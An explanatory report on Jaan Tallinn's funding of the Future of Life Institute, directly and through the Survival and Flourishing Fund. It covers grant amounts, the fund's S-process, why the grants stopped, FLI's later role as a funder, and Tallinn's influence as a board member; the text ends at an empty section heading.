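# Jaan Tallinn's funding of the Future of Life Institute, directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

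## Who are the donor, the fund and the recipient, and how does the money move?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, mainly artificial intelligence. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his money at Skype, co-founded FLI in 2014, sits on its board and has donated to it. He made some of these donations with the help of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects and evaluates grant applications so that donors, mainly Tallinn, can decide where to give.

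Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, according to a biography on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's website. He later invested in start-ups, including the London AI company DeepMind, where he was also a director. *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity* (Kahn, 2020) traces his fear of superhuman AI to that investment. Besides FLI, he co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. An existential risk is one that could kill off humanity or ruin its prospects for good. *Jaan TALLINN* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2023) also lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit in the field.

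A business publication put his fortune at $900 million in 2019. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of it in cryptocurrency, and that if he had sold it before donating, he would have owed capital gains tax and had less to give. So he paid for safety research at Faculty, a London AI company, with 350 Ether and 50 Bitcoin, then worth about $750,000.

Five people founded FLI in March 2014, according to the 2022 version of Wikipedia's article *Future of Life Institute*: Tallinn; the physicists Max Tegmark of MIT and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz; the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *Our people* page lists the same five as its entire board. Tegmark is chair, Aguirre is president and chief executive, Chita-Tegmark is secretary, and Krakovna and Tallinn are ordinary members.

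Volunteers ran FLI at first, with Krakovna coordinating them. FLI's *About us* page now describes a full-time staff of more than 20, mostly in policy, outreach and grantmaking. The longer staff list on *Our people* has 38 names, 20 of them under policy. According to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry, the policy work targets the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. FLI has also made grants almost from the start. Its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, four years before SFF existed.

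### Three routes from Tallinn to FLI

The simplest route is a direct gift from Tallinn to FLI. No outside evaluator has a say, and the public learns of the gift only if Tallinn or FLI reports it.

The second route is an SFF grant round. Evaluators work out an amount for FLI, Tallinn accepts or changes it, and the money is his. When SFF publishes these grants, it lists "Jaan Tallinn" as the source. On the third route, the money comes from an SFF account, so the listed source is "SFF".

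The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) records that FLI received one grant of each of the last two kinds in a single round. Both went directly to FLI, not through another charity, as general support, which FLI could spend on any of its work. The EA Forum entry credits SFF as an institutional funder of FLI and does not separate the two sources. This shorthand is common, but it obscures how much more came from Tallinn, whose own grants to all recipients in that round totaled about $2.7 million, compared with $650,000 from SFF's account.

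SFF calls itself a "virtual fund", a website and a set of procedures that help donors choose where to give. It has little money of its own, and the money it does control sits in a donor-advised fund (DAF) at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A DAF is an account at a charity. Donors give up ownership of the money they put in, the charity holds it, and the account's adviser tells the charity where to send it. A company called Survival and Flourishing Corp develops SFF's software and handles some of the payments.

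The first money in the SFF DAF came from Tallinn through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that started work in 2017. BERI's *BERI Grant Proposal 2017* (2017) describes its work as administrative, logistical, technical "and occasionally financial support" for people working to reduce existential risks. Its financial support soon grew. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reports that Tallinn gave about $5 million to BERI's grants programme in December 2017.

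BERI then decided to give up its part in Tallinn's grants to charities. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, relayed the news in August 2019 that other teams would take over the work and that Andrew Critch would oversee the move. Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher who had co-founded BERI, set up SFF with Tallinn's support. BERI's programme for grants to organisations gave the new fund about $2 million in 2019, and SFF states that Tallinn's donations had paid for that programme.

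The path from Tallinn to BERI to the SFF DAF is on record only for that initial sum. The DAF's entries total $920,000 in the late 2019 round and $650,000 in the late 2020 round. That leaves a little over $400,000 of the original money for everything else the account paid out in those two years, including its share of the early 2020 round. If it paid out more than that, someone added money, and SFF does not name the donor. Tallinn is the obvious guess, but without confirmation, a careful count of his giving should list the DAF's grants separately.

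BERI may have been a fourth route. It made grants to FLI in the autumn of 2017, before Tallinn's $5 million arrived, and Rice's timeline gives no source for the money.

### How the S-process sets an amount

SFF's method for arriving at grant amounts is the S-process, short for "simulation process". The evaluators are "recommenders", and the people or bodies whose money is at stake are "funders". Six recommenders took part in the round of late 2019, Critch among them, and six in the round of late 2020, when only Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad agreed to let SFF publish their names. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) gave its clearest account of the procedure in the announcement for the second half of that year, a round in which FLI had joined Tallinn as a funder. Put together with the earlier announcements, it runs like this:

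1. Each recommender draws up a marginal value function for each application. This is a curve that gives the worth of the next dollar at every level of funding. It normally slopes down, since the first $50,000 may keep a small team alive and the tenth may do very little.
2. The recommenders discuss their evaluations and revise their curves. They choose the topics by approval voting, in which everyone may back as many topics as they like. The inputs become final at the end of the last meeting.
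3. The funders draw curves too, but theirs are about the recommenders: how much is it worth to let this person direct the next dollar?
4. The software computes the grants. The recommenders take turns, and on each turn the next portion of money goes wherever that recommender's curves put the highest value.
5. The funders look at the result and may adjust it before they settle on their final amounts.

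The "simulation" refers to re-running the process, which lets a funder change how much to trust one recommender and immediately see which applicants would gain or lose.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a funder has $40,000 to give away in slices of $10,000. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, consider two applicants, an institute and a laboratory. The table shows the value that Ana and Ben put on each successive slice.

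| Recommender and applicant | 1st slice | 2nd slice | 3rd slice | 4th slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, institute | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ana, laboratory | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ben, institute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, laboratory | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose the funder trusts Ana and Ben equally, so they take turns. Ana goes first and picks the institute, because she values its first slice at 10 and the laboratory's at 7. Ben picks the laboratory. Each applicant now has $10,000, so Ana compares their second slices and picks the institute again, because she values its slice at 8 and the laboratory's at 6. Ben picks the laboratory again. Each applicant ends up with $20,000, even though Ben thinks the institute is worth nothing.

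Averaging the two opinions would have given the laboratory all $40,000, because its four slices average 8.5, 7.5, 6.5 and 5.5, while the institute's best slice averages 5.

Now suppose the funder trusts Ben more. On the funder's curves, Ben's first three slices are worth 10, 8 and 6, and Ana's first two are worth 9 and 5. The four highest values are 10, 9, 8 and 6, so Ben gets three turns and Ana gets one. The laboratory gets $30,000 and the institute $10,000. The funder might decide that $10,000 is too little to be of use and raise the institute's grant to $15,000 by hand.

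This example follows SFF's description in using falling value curves, turn-taking, separate curves for trust in each recommender, and a final adjustment by the funder. The slice sizes are made up, and the way the funder's curves set the order of turns is a simplification, since SFF does not explain that step in its announcements.

### Reading SFF's lists

Ana's institute illustrates a deliberate feature of the system. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) explains that the design favours things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over things that everyone is excited to fund, and SFF has repeated this in later rounds. A grant to FLI is therefore good evidence that somebody on the panel rated FLI highly, but poor evidence of what the panel as a whole thought.

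One panel can favour a grantee much more than the average recommender does. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) split its recommenders into a main panel of six and two specialised panels of three each. It also added a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated participant whose curves average everyone else's. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group in Berkeley. One specialised panel accounted for $1.561 million of this, the main panel for $46,000, and the Synthetic Mean Recommender for nothing.

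Under the rules for late 2019 and late 2020, any single recommender could also veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. The funder could still pay the grant, but it would not appear on the round's list. SFF promised to eventually publish all of its own grants on its homepage, endorsed or not, but made no such promise for Tallinn's. Tallinn could therefore have made a grant to FLI in those rounds that one recommender blocked from the list and that was never published, although nothing suggests that this happened. By late 2023 SFF was describing a milder rule, under which a grant stays on the list and an asterisk marks each recommender who wants to publicly disown it.

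A grant's appearance on the lists also does not prove that it was paid. SFF warned in both of those early announcements that some grants might fall through if they were difficult or slow to finalise, and that others might be added later.

The process also does not bind the funders, who may use what they learn in a round to make grants that the round never endorsed. In the second half of 2023, for example, the S-process recommended $223,000 of Tallinn's money for Tegmark's research group at MIT. Tallinn had already decided independently, before the round ended, to give $1 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) noted that his figure replaced the recommendation. The money went to MIT, not FLI, but the case is relevant because Tegmark chairs FLI's board. The gift is visible only because Tegmark's group was in the round, so SFF had an entry for the group where it could record the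 gift.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) rounds in 2019 and 2020 were much smaller than its current ones. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* page lists totals, across all funders and recipients, of $2.01 million for late 2019, $1.82 million for the first half of 2020 and $3.625 million for the second half. SFF expects $63.64 million to be distributed in its main 2026 round, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz is funding alongside Tallinn.

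## How much has FLI received, and when?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists six grants to FLI, totaling $640,000, from three rounds in 2019 and 2020. All six were for general support and went directly to FLI. SFF names its rounds by quarter or half-year, so 2019-Q3 is the third quarter of 2019 and 2020-H1 is the first half of 2020.

| Round | Jaan Tallinn | SFF DAF | Jed McCaleb | Total |
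|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | none | $130,000 | none | $130,000 |
| 2020-H1 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| 2020-H2 | $347,000 | $23,000 | none | $370,000 |
| All rounds | $377,000 | $253,000 | $10,000 | $640,000 |

Jed McCaleb, a programmer who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, was an independent funder in both 2020 rounds. His $10,000 is the only part of the total that clearly did not come from Tallinn.

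About 59% of the money is in Tallinn's name, largely because of a $347,000 grant in late 2020, which makes up 92% of what he gave FLI under his own name through SFF. Before then, the DAF had given $230,000 and Tallinn $30,000. In late 2020 Tallinn gave more than the DAF, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not explain why in its announcement. Both funders heard from the same six recommenders, but they may have trusted them to different degrees or adjusted the results by hand.

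The two late 2020 grants presumably came from a single application. In its *SFF org funding application for 2020-h2* (2020), the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asked for one application per organisation by September 5, 2020, and planned to pay the grants that December. If it kept to that schedule, FLI received the $370,000 by the end of the year.

### How much of the total began as Tallinn's money?

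The DAF's $253,000 is harder to trace, because the account went on to give away more than the $2 million or so of Tallinn's money that it started with. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists grants from the account totaling $880,000 in 2019-Q3, $920,000 in 2019-Q4 and $650,000 in each of the two 2020 rounds, or $3.1 million in all. (One of the late 2020 grants is listed with "SAF" as its source, apparently a misprint.) If SFF paid all of these grants in full, about $1.1 million came from either new donations or growth in the account's investments.

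By the end of 2019 the DAF's grants came to $1.8 million, which the original money could cover, so FLI's first $130,000 almost certainly began as a gift from Tallinn to BERI. The $100,000 from early 2020 was part of a round that totaled much more than what remained of the original money. By the time of the $23,000 grant in late 2020, the original money had run out, at least on paper.

The two grants in Tallinn's own name and the first DAF grant total $507,000, which can be attributed to him with some confidence. The maximum is $630,000, which assumes that he also supplied whatever the DAF received later.

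### No grants since 2020

FLI received no grants in any later round on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, which in November 2026 ran up to the main round of 2026. Between FLI's last grant and that round, the list includes six half-yearly rounds from 2021 to 2023, three sets of grants from 2024 and the 2025 round. FLI is named in two of these as a funder.

The list contains only successful applicants, so it doesn't show whether FLI applied again and got nothing or stopped applying. The second seems more likely, because the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin made a very large gift to FLI in 2021.

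The 2026 results may also be incomplete. The Survival and Flourishing Fund announced three themed rounds for the year, on climate change, animal welfare, and "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment". SFF's list of recommendations has no entries under those headings, but SFF warns that recent ones might not be on it yet. SFF originally expected to give $20 million to $40 million across all its 2026 rounds, including $14 million to $28 million in the main one, leaving roughly $6 million to $12 million for the themed rounds. None of the themes is close to FLI's work on AI, so a grant to FLI from those rounds would be surprising.

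### Where the $500,000 figure comes from

The EA Forum's entry on FLI puts SFF's support at $500,000, which is $140,000 less than the total on SFF's own list. There are two ways to reach exactly that figure:

- Add FLI's grants from 2019-Q3 ($130,000) to those from 2020-H2 ($370,000), and leave out 2020-H1.
- Add the grants from Tallinn and the DAF in 2020-H1 ($130,000) to those in 2020-H2 ($370,000), and leave out 2019-Q3 and McCaleb.

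By coincidence, Tallinn and the DAF together gave FLI the same amount in early 2020 as the DAF alone had given the year before.

The EA Forum's footnotes point to the second explanation, since they cite SFF's announcements for 2020-H1 and 2020-H2 but nothing from 2019-Q3. The editors may have left out McCaleb because he was not part of SFF, although by that logic they should have left out Tallinn's own grants too. Or they may have rounded $510,000 down.

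The forum footnotes label the two announcements "2019a" and "2019b", so readers could easily think the count includes a 2019 round. An online bibliography also misdates the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* to 2019, though the announcement covers grants for the first half of 2020.

The $500,000 figure was already in a version of the entry that described FLI's funding as of July 2022, and the editors kept it when they rewrote the paragraph. It is about right as the sum of two rounds but too low as a total for SFF. It also includes $377,000 that Tallinn, rather than the fund, gave in his own name.

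### What SFF's list cannot prove

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list does not record whether FLI received the money. The fund's late 2020 announcement gives the same two amounts for FLI as its homepage, so there is no sign that the fund revised them, but this does not prove that FLI received them. The fund also says the announcement's table contains only "most" of the endorsed recommendations.

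The table also omits grants that a recommender vetoed. Comparing the listed grants with the totals SFF gives elsewhere provides weak evidence of how much might be missing. The grants for late 2020 add up to $3.605 million, $20,000 less than SFF's total for the round, and those for 2019-Q4 and 2020-H1 match SFF's totals exactly. If the totals include vetoed grants, very little is missing from these rounds, and FLI cannot have received a large unlisted grant in any of them. But SFF may have calculated the totals from the endorsed grants alone, in which case they can't show whether any vetoed grants are missing.

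The homepage has a much larger gap for 2019-Q4. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcement lists 14 grants from the DAF and 15 from Tallinn, but the homepage lists only the DAF's 14. Any total of Tallinn's giving based on the homepage therefore leaves out those 15 grants, worth $1.09 million.

FLI is on neither version of the 2019-Q4 list, so this omission does not change its total. But it raises some doubt about 2019-Q3, the round before, for which the homepage also lists only grants from the DAF. Tallinn may not have taken part in that round as a separate funder. If he did, SFF could have left out his grants too, and one of them could have gone to FLI.

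### Tegmark's group and the Future of Life Foundation

An entry on the list can also be too low. For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's homepage shows $223,000 from Tallinn to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, although he had decided to give $1 million. SFF noted no such change to FLI's late 2020 grants, but the amounts on the homepage are the output of the process and may differ from what Tallinn paid.

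The MIT grant does not belong in either figure for FLI's total, because the money went to the university. Including the $1 million grant would more than double the total from FLI's six grants.

The Future of Life Foundation, a separate organisation that FLI set up to help start new ones, does not appear on SFF's list as a recipient or a funder. Other names on the list are easy to confuse with FLI's. In early 2020, McCaleb gave $10,000 to FLI and another $10,000 to the Future of Humanity Foundation. The Future Society and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute also received grants that year.

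### Gifts outside SFF

Tallinn supported FLI well before SFF existed. In an early description, still available in a start-up directory on a Spanish government website, FLI thanks Tallinn and Matt Wage, a financial trader who gave away much of his income, for seed funding. FLI describes itself there as "volunteer-run", so the text probably dates from the first years after 2014. It does not include the amount or each man's share.

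The same directory lists two grants to FLI, of $1.2 million and $483,000, without a date or donor. These may not be the seed funding. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, is at least as likely to have made them, since the EA Forum lists $1.9 million in grants from it to FLI.

Tallinn's total here excludes BERI's autumn 2017 grants to FLI, because the source of that money is not on record. A BERI grant to FLI from 2018 would be easier to attribute to him, because by then BERI had his $5 million to spend.

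Any other direct gift from Tallinn could be hard to identify. FLI received 1,500 donations between its founding and December 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry, which cites FLI's funding page. That count does not separate Tallinn's gifts from anyone else's.

Official filings would be of limited help. US charities report their large donors to the tax authorities with their annual return, Form 990, but the public copy normally leaves out the names, so FLI's returns can confirm its income for a year but not Tallinn's share of it. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds the SFF DAF, has to name the organisations it pays. But it manages accounts for many donors and reports one combined figure for each recipient, so a payment to FLI on its return would not necessarily have come from the SFF DAF.

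FLI also lobbies in Brussels, and nonprofits on the EU Transparency Register must name only contributors whose gifts exceed both €10,000 and a tenth of the organisation's annual budget. Once FLI had Buterin's money, Tallinn could have given a substantial sum without reaching that threshold.

The most useful record is Tallinn's own philanthropy page, where he publishes the results of his giving each year and where a direct gift to FLI should appear. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) reported that his donations had funded $51 million in "endpoint grants" in 2024, his term for money that reaches the organisation doing the work, as opposed to overhead. SFF's homepage lists about $39 million from him under its 2024 headings, none of it for FLI.

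Timing probably explains part of the $12 million difference. Some grants from the 2023 rounds may not have reached their recipients until 2024, and Tallinn mentions 2024 grants that were slow to pay out. He could also have given to FLI directly or through another programme without the gift appearing on SFF's list. In the second half of 2023, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, he was the largest funder of both its own round and Lightspeed Grants, a parallel programme with different recommenders and a similar pool of applicants.

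## Why did Tallinn give, and where does FLI stand among his grantees?

Tallinn has said how much he plans to give away and what kinds of organisation he likes to support, but he is not known to have given a reason for any particular grant to FLI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives no reason either, listing all six grants only as "general support". The best available evidence is what he has said about his giving as a whole and how FLI's grants compare with those to other grantees.

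### What Tallinn has said about his giving

In 2018, the year before FLI's first SFF grant, Tallinn said his strategy was to spread his money widely. When he came across capable people who wanted to reduce existential risk, he gave them seed money. If they stayed in the field and got things done, he gave them more. He had supported 10 to 20 organisations and projects this way over about ten years. Nearly all were nonprofits, because he thought that anyone who aims at both profit and the good of the world has to trade one off against the other.

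He had also decided to give faster. He saw a serious chance that the human economy would not survive the arrival of human-level AI, in which case his savings would be worthless.

FLI fits this pattern fairly well. Tallinn helped to seed it, it lasted, and the SFF grants grew from $130,000 in 2019 to $370,000 in late 2020. It also suited another of his aims, to make worrying about AI respectable. He spoke of the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference FLI held in 2017, as something "we" had done. But when an interviewer asked him where a donor's next dollar would do the most good, he suggested BERI rather than FLI. He thought BERI already relied on him for too much of its money.

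His best-known commitment sets how much he gives, not who receives it. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, Tallinn (2020) committed to giving, each year from 2020 to 2024, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. This was a cautious promise, since he kept most of his fortune in cryptocurrency. Selling 20,000 ether at any time in the year would raise at least the minimum, before tax, and if the price crashed, the minimum would fall too.

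In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, so his commitment was $14.4 million. He reported giving $22 million. For 2024, Tallinn (2025) put the lowest price at $2,100 and the commitment at $42 million. His $51 million in endpoint grants exceeded that, and he spent another $2 million on administration and philanthropic software.

The pledge probably had little to do with the grants to FLI. Ether fell to roughly $100 in March 2020, so if he used the same formula that year, he owed only about $2 million. SFF lists $3.6 million in grants under his own name for 2020. He could have left out FLI's $377,000 and still easily met the pledge.

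Tallinn kept giving after his pledge ended with 2024. He made more than $4 million in endpoint grants in the first quarter of 2025 and promised at least $10 million to that year's SFF round, which went on to recommend $34.33 million. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving away the rest of his money, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive, he said he did not. He was unsure how much time was left, and said that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it would not be obvious what to spend it on.

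### How his priorities changed

Tallinn also publishes a list of priorities, which SFF passes on to its recommenders as guidance, though they are free to support work outside it. By the mid-2020s the list included several ways to restrain AI developers: liability laws, labelling rules, certification of data centres, speed limits, committees with a veto, and a global off-switch. He later agreed with a critic that the list badly needed an update.

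The 2026 programme is much broader. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to spend $2 million to $4 million of Tallinn's money on each of three themed rounds, including one on animal welfare, for work that earlier rounds may not have supported. The main round also has a "Freedom Track", about preventing concentrations of authority, and a "Fairness Track", about using AI to empower people with little power.

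These documents are too late to explain grants from 2019 and 2020, but they make it harder to argue that the grants stopped because FLI no longer matched his interests. In March 2023, FLI organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, which is close to the restraints on his list.

### What the money could have paid for

FLI had many projects in 2019 and 2020 that these grants could have funded. It campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons and produced podcasts on AI and existential risk. In 2020 it commented on the European Commission's plans for AI regulation and joined France and Finland in following up on the AI recommendations in a United Nations plan for digital cooperation. It also gave its annual Future of Life Award to William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov for helping to eradicate smallpox.

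Tallinn sometimes gives money for a specific purpose. In 2024 he gave the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) $300,000 for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers export controls on chips. No similar grant to FLI is on record, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that he paid for a particular FLI campaign through SFF.

### Where FLI ranked in 2019 and 2020

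FLI's position among grantees varied a great deal by round and by funding source. The table compares each FLI grant from Tallinn or the SFF DAF with the other grants from the same source in the same round.

| Round | Source | Grant to FLI | Source's total | FLI's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | SFF DAF | $130,000 | $880,000 | 3rd of 6 |
| 2020-H1 | SFF DAF | $100,000 | $650,000 | 4th of 5 |
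| 2020-H1 | Jaan Tallinn | $30,000 | $920,000 | Joint 8th of 13 |
| 2020-H2 | SFF DAF | $23,000 | $650,000 | 7th of 8 |
| 2020-H2 | Jaan Tallinn | $347,000 | $2,705,000 | 3rd of 16 |

In the 2019-Q3 round, the two larger grants went to the careers charity 80,000 Hours ($280,000) and the discussion site LessWrong ($260,000). The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn also co-founded, received the smallest grant, $40,000.

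In early 2020, Tallinn gave FLI $30,000, far less than the $280,000 he gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the same amount he gave one man towards a master's degree in mental health. Another $100,000 from the DAF and $10,000 from McCaleb raised FLI to joint sixth of the round's 14 recipients.

In late 2020, by contrast, FLI received more from Tallinn than any other grantee except MIRI ($543,000) and the Center for Human-Compatible AI ($779,000), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Both mainly do technical research, so FLI was his largest policy and outreach grantee in that round by a wide margin.

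FLI ranked fourth in total funding from all funders across the three rounds in which it received anything. MIRI received $883,000, the Center for Human-Compatible AI $779,000, LessWrong $690,000 and FLI $640,000. FLI was a major grantee for a short time, mostly because of one round.

### How later policy groups compare

FLI's total is small compared with Tallinn's later grants to policy and advocacy groups. The next table totals the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists in his name. Matching pledges have their own column because a group has to raise outside money to collect them. Tallinn described these pledges as an experiment to get applicants to raise funds more widely, since SFF's money had become "ridiculously contested".

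| Grantee | Years | Grants from Tallinn | Matching pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2021–2026 | $4.91 million | $688,000 |
| CAIS Action Fund | 2023–2025 | $3.81 million | none |
| CAIS | 2023–2026 | $3.80 million | $357,000 |
| AI Policy Institute | 2024–2025 | $2.08 million | none |
| PauseAI Global | 2026 | $1.02 million | none |
| FLI | 2020 | $377,000 | none |

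The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, formerly Alpenglow, is a British think tank on extreme risks. The CAIS Action Fund is the advocacy arm of CAIS, the AI Policy Institute is known for polling Americans about AI, and PauseAI Global campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI Global's one grant from Tallinn is larger than FLI's six combined. FLI would still be at the bottom of the table even if its row included everything from the DAF.

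The think tank's total is probably too low. SFF's homepage counts only $60,000 from Tallinn for it in the second half of 2023, but SFF's announcement for that round also lists a $577,000 "speculation grant" (an advance made before a round ends) and $226,500 of his money through Lightspeed Grants.

These groups also had support from more than one evaluator. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the six-person main panel accounted for $1.508 million of the CAIS Action Fund's $1.621 million and nearly all of the think tank's $1.083 million. The AI Policy Institute's $142,000 that year came entirely from the Freedom panel. A year later, the recommendation for the institute had risen to $1.635 million, with more than half from the main panel.

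But the raw totals exaggerate the difference, since Tallinn was giving away far more money by then. FLI's $377,000 was about 10% of the grants in his name on SFF's list for 2020. CAIS received $2.4 million from him in 2024, about 6% of his listed grants that year, or 13% including the Action Fund. So FLI's share of his grants in 2020 was about as large as that of CAIS and its Action Fund at their peak, though FLI had that share for only one year, when his budget was small.

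All of these comparisons depend on SFF's list. Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy isn't on it, although the list covers roughly three quarters of the endpoint grants he reported for 2024.

### Why the grants stopped

The most likely explanation is that FLI no longer needed the money. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave it cryptocurrency valued at $665.8 million, about a thousand times the total of all six grants on SFF's list.

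That valuation overstates what FLI could spend. Much of the gift was in Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency whose price had just soared, and selling such a large number of coins would push the price down. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes the gift as "major" and unconditional, and says that part of it serves as an endowment, but gives no figure for the sale. The exact amount hardly matters here, because even a tenth of the valuation would have been about $67 million.

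Such a gift would have affected the S-process's results even if nobody at SFF had made a decision about FLI. A recommender could admire FLI as much in 2022 as in 2020 and still see almost no value in giving it another $100,000.

There are other possible explanations, and some of them are easy to test:

- **Tallinn stopped funding policy work.** He did the opposite. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience received $1.013 million from him in the first half of 2021, the first round after FLI's last grant.
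- **He avoided groups on whose boards he sat.** He was on the CAIS board by 2023, and he went on to give it millions.
- **He lost interest in the organisations he had co-founded.** The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk received $145,000 from him in that same 2021 round.
- **FLI simply stopped applying.** This may well be true, but it can't be the full explanation, because he also had a way to give without an application.

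That other way is SFF's Initiative Committee, in which Tallinn, two SFF advisers and a few anonymous voters discuss possible grants. The committee approaches organisations itself and does not take applications. SFF lists 28 of the committee's grants for 2024, worth $16.6 million, and none went to FLI. They include $1.3 million for CAIS, $1 million for the CAIS Action Fund and $300,000 for the AI Policy Institute.

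The timing fits less well, because FLI is also missing from the first round of 2021, and applications for that round may have been due before Buterin's gift arrived. If so, the gift cannot explain why FLI didn't apply, although it could still explain why FLI had received nothing by the end of the round. Missing one round would not be unusual in any case, since FLI was also absent from 2019-Q4, between two rounds in which it received grants.

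Neither Tallinn nor FLI is known to have said that the gift was the reason. That explanation is based on the timing, how SFF values an extra dollar, and the weakness of the other explanations.

### FLI's accounts and its other early donors

FLI still funds itself mostly from its endowment. In the previous year's edition of its *Finances* page, FLI estimated its 2024 spending at $17 million, before an audit. About 49% of that went to other organisations as grants. Income from "individual and new donors" was $85,000, or 0.5% of spending, and the endowment covered the difference.

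That figure limits how much of Tallinn's unlisted $12 million for 2024 could have gone to FLI. If FLI counted his gifts as coming from an individual donor, he gave it no more than $85,000 that year. A payment through a foundation or a donor-advised fund might fall into another category, but with an income that small, FLI is unlikely to have received a large gift from anyone.

FLI's spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025, according to its audited accounts. It spent $26.7 million on grants, $6.5 million on outside contractors and professional fees, $5.8 million on media and outreach, and $5 million on staff. FLI again did little fundraising and covered the shortfall from its own funds. The $640,000 from SFF's list would cover about five days of spending at that rate.

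Tallinn was not the largest donor in the early years either. In January 2015 Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million, more than 15 times the total on SFF's list, and FLI credits him with the seed money for its first programme of grants to AI safety researchers. Fortune (2020) reported that both men also gave to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. FLI now refuses money from AI companies and names Musk's SpaceXAI as one of them.

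Open Philanthropy's grants total $1.9 million according to the EA Forum, or three times the SFF total. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round in 2026.

The totals understate how useful the SFF grants may have been. Musk's money was for a programme that passed it on to researchers, while FLI could use SFF's general support to pay its own staff. The $370,000 at the end of 2020 could have made a real difference to an organisation that had begun with volunteers, although it was trivial compared with Buterin's gift soon afterwards.

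### From grantee to funder

Three years after its last SFF grant, FLI was on the other side of the process. In the second half of 2023 it joined Tallinn as a funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists four grants from FLI, worth $1.548 million:

| Recipient | From FLI | From Tallinn |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $769,000 | $60,000 |
| The Future Society | $365,000 | $11,000 |
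| Oxford China Policy Lab | $252,000 | $1,000 |
| AI Impacts | $162,000 | $179,000 |

FLI's grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was larger than the total FLI had received in the grants SFF lists. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, had received grants alongside FLI in both 2020 rounds. In the first round, Tallinn gave it $130,000 and FLI $30,000.

On these figures, FLI supplied 86% of the money for the four groups. The real split was probably more even, because the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had already received a $577,000 advance. Across the whole round, FLI's grants made up about 17% of the $9.16 million that SFF's own process recommended, and Tallinn supplied the rest.

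In 2024 FLI put $1 million into a smaller SFF round on "flexible hardware-enabled governors", or FlexHEGs. These are safeguards, built into AI chips or attached to them, that could enforce rules about how people use the chips. Tallinn contributed $2.7 million and the biotechnology entrepreneur Blake Borgeson $400,000.

This time FLI and Tallinn did not fund any of the same projects. FLI's money went to the University of Southern California ($493,000), Oregon State University ($254,000), a joint project of Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the University of Massachusetts Amherst ($209,000), the Montreal research institute Mila ($23,000) and CAIS ($21,000). Tallinn's went to the companies Amodo Design, Earendil and TamperSec. SFF doesn't explain the division, but a likely reason is that a US charity can give to universities and other charities with much less legal work than to companies.

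FLI contributed $2.55 million as an SFF funder across the two rounds, four times what it received as a grantee. It has not funded either of the main rounds since, though it has continued to make grants outside SFF.

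## What influence does a donor who is also a director have?

FLI treats Tallinn as the only donor with any influence over its positions. It has published two accounts of his role, and the newer one is more cautiously worded, though his seat on the board has not changed.

In the version of its *Finances* page with 2024 figures, the Future of Life Institute wrote that donors do not influence its positions, "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn". A year later, it wrote instead that Tallinn "has donated to FLI in the past" and described him as one of five decision-makers, all bound by the same conflict-of-interest rules. It still treated him as the exception, adding that "no other donor past or present" influences its positions.

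FLI also changed its account of who sets policy. In the older version, the board and staff decide on positions. In the newer one, staff develop positions and the board makes sure they fit FLI's mission. If the practice has changed too, directors are less involved in the details than before. But FLI may only have reworded its description of the same arrangement, and a board that can reject a position as contrary to the mission still has the final say.

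### What the conflict-of-interest policy requires

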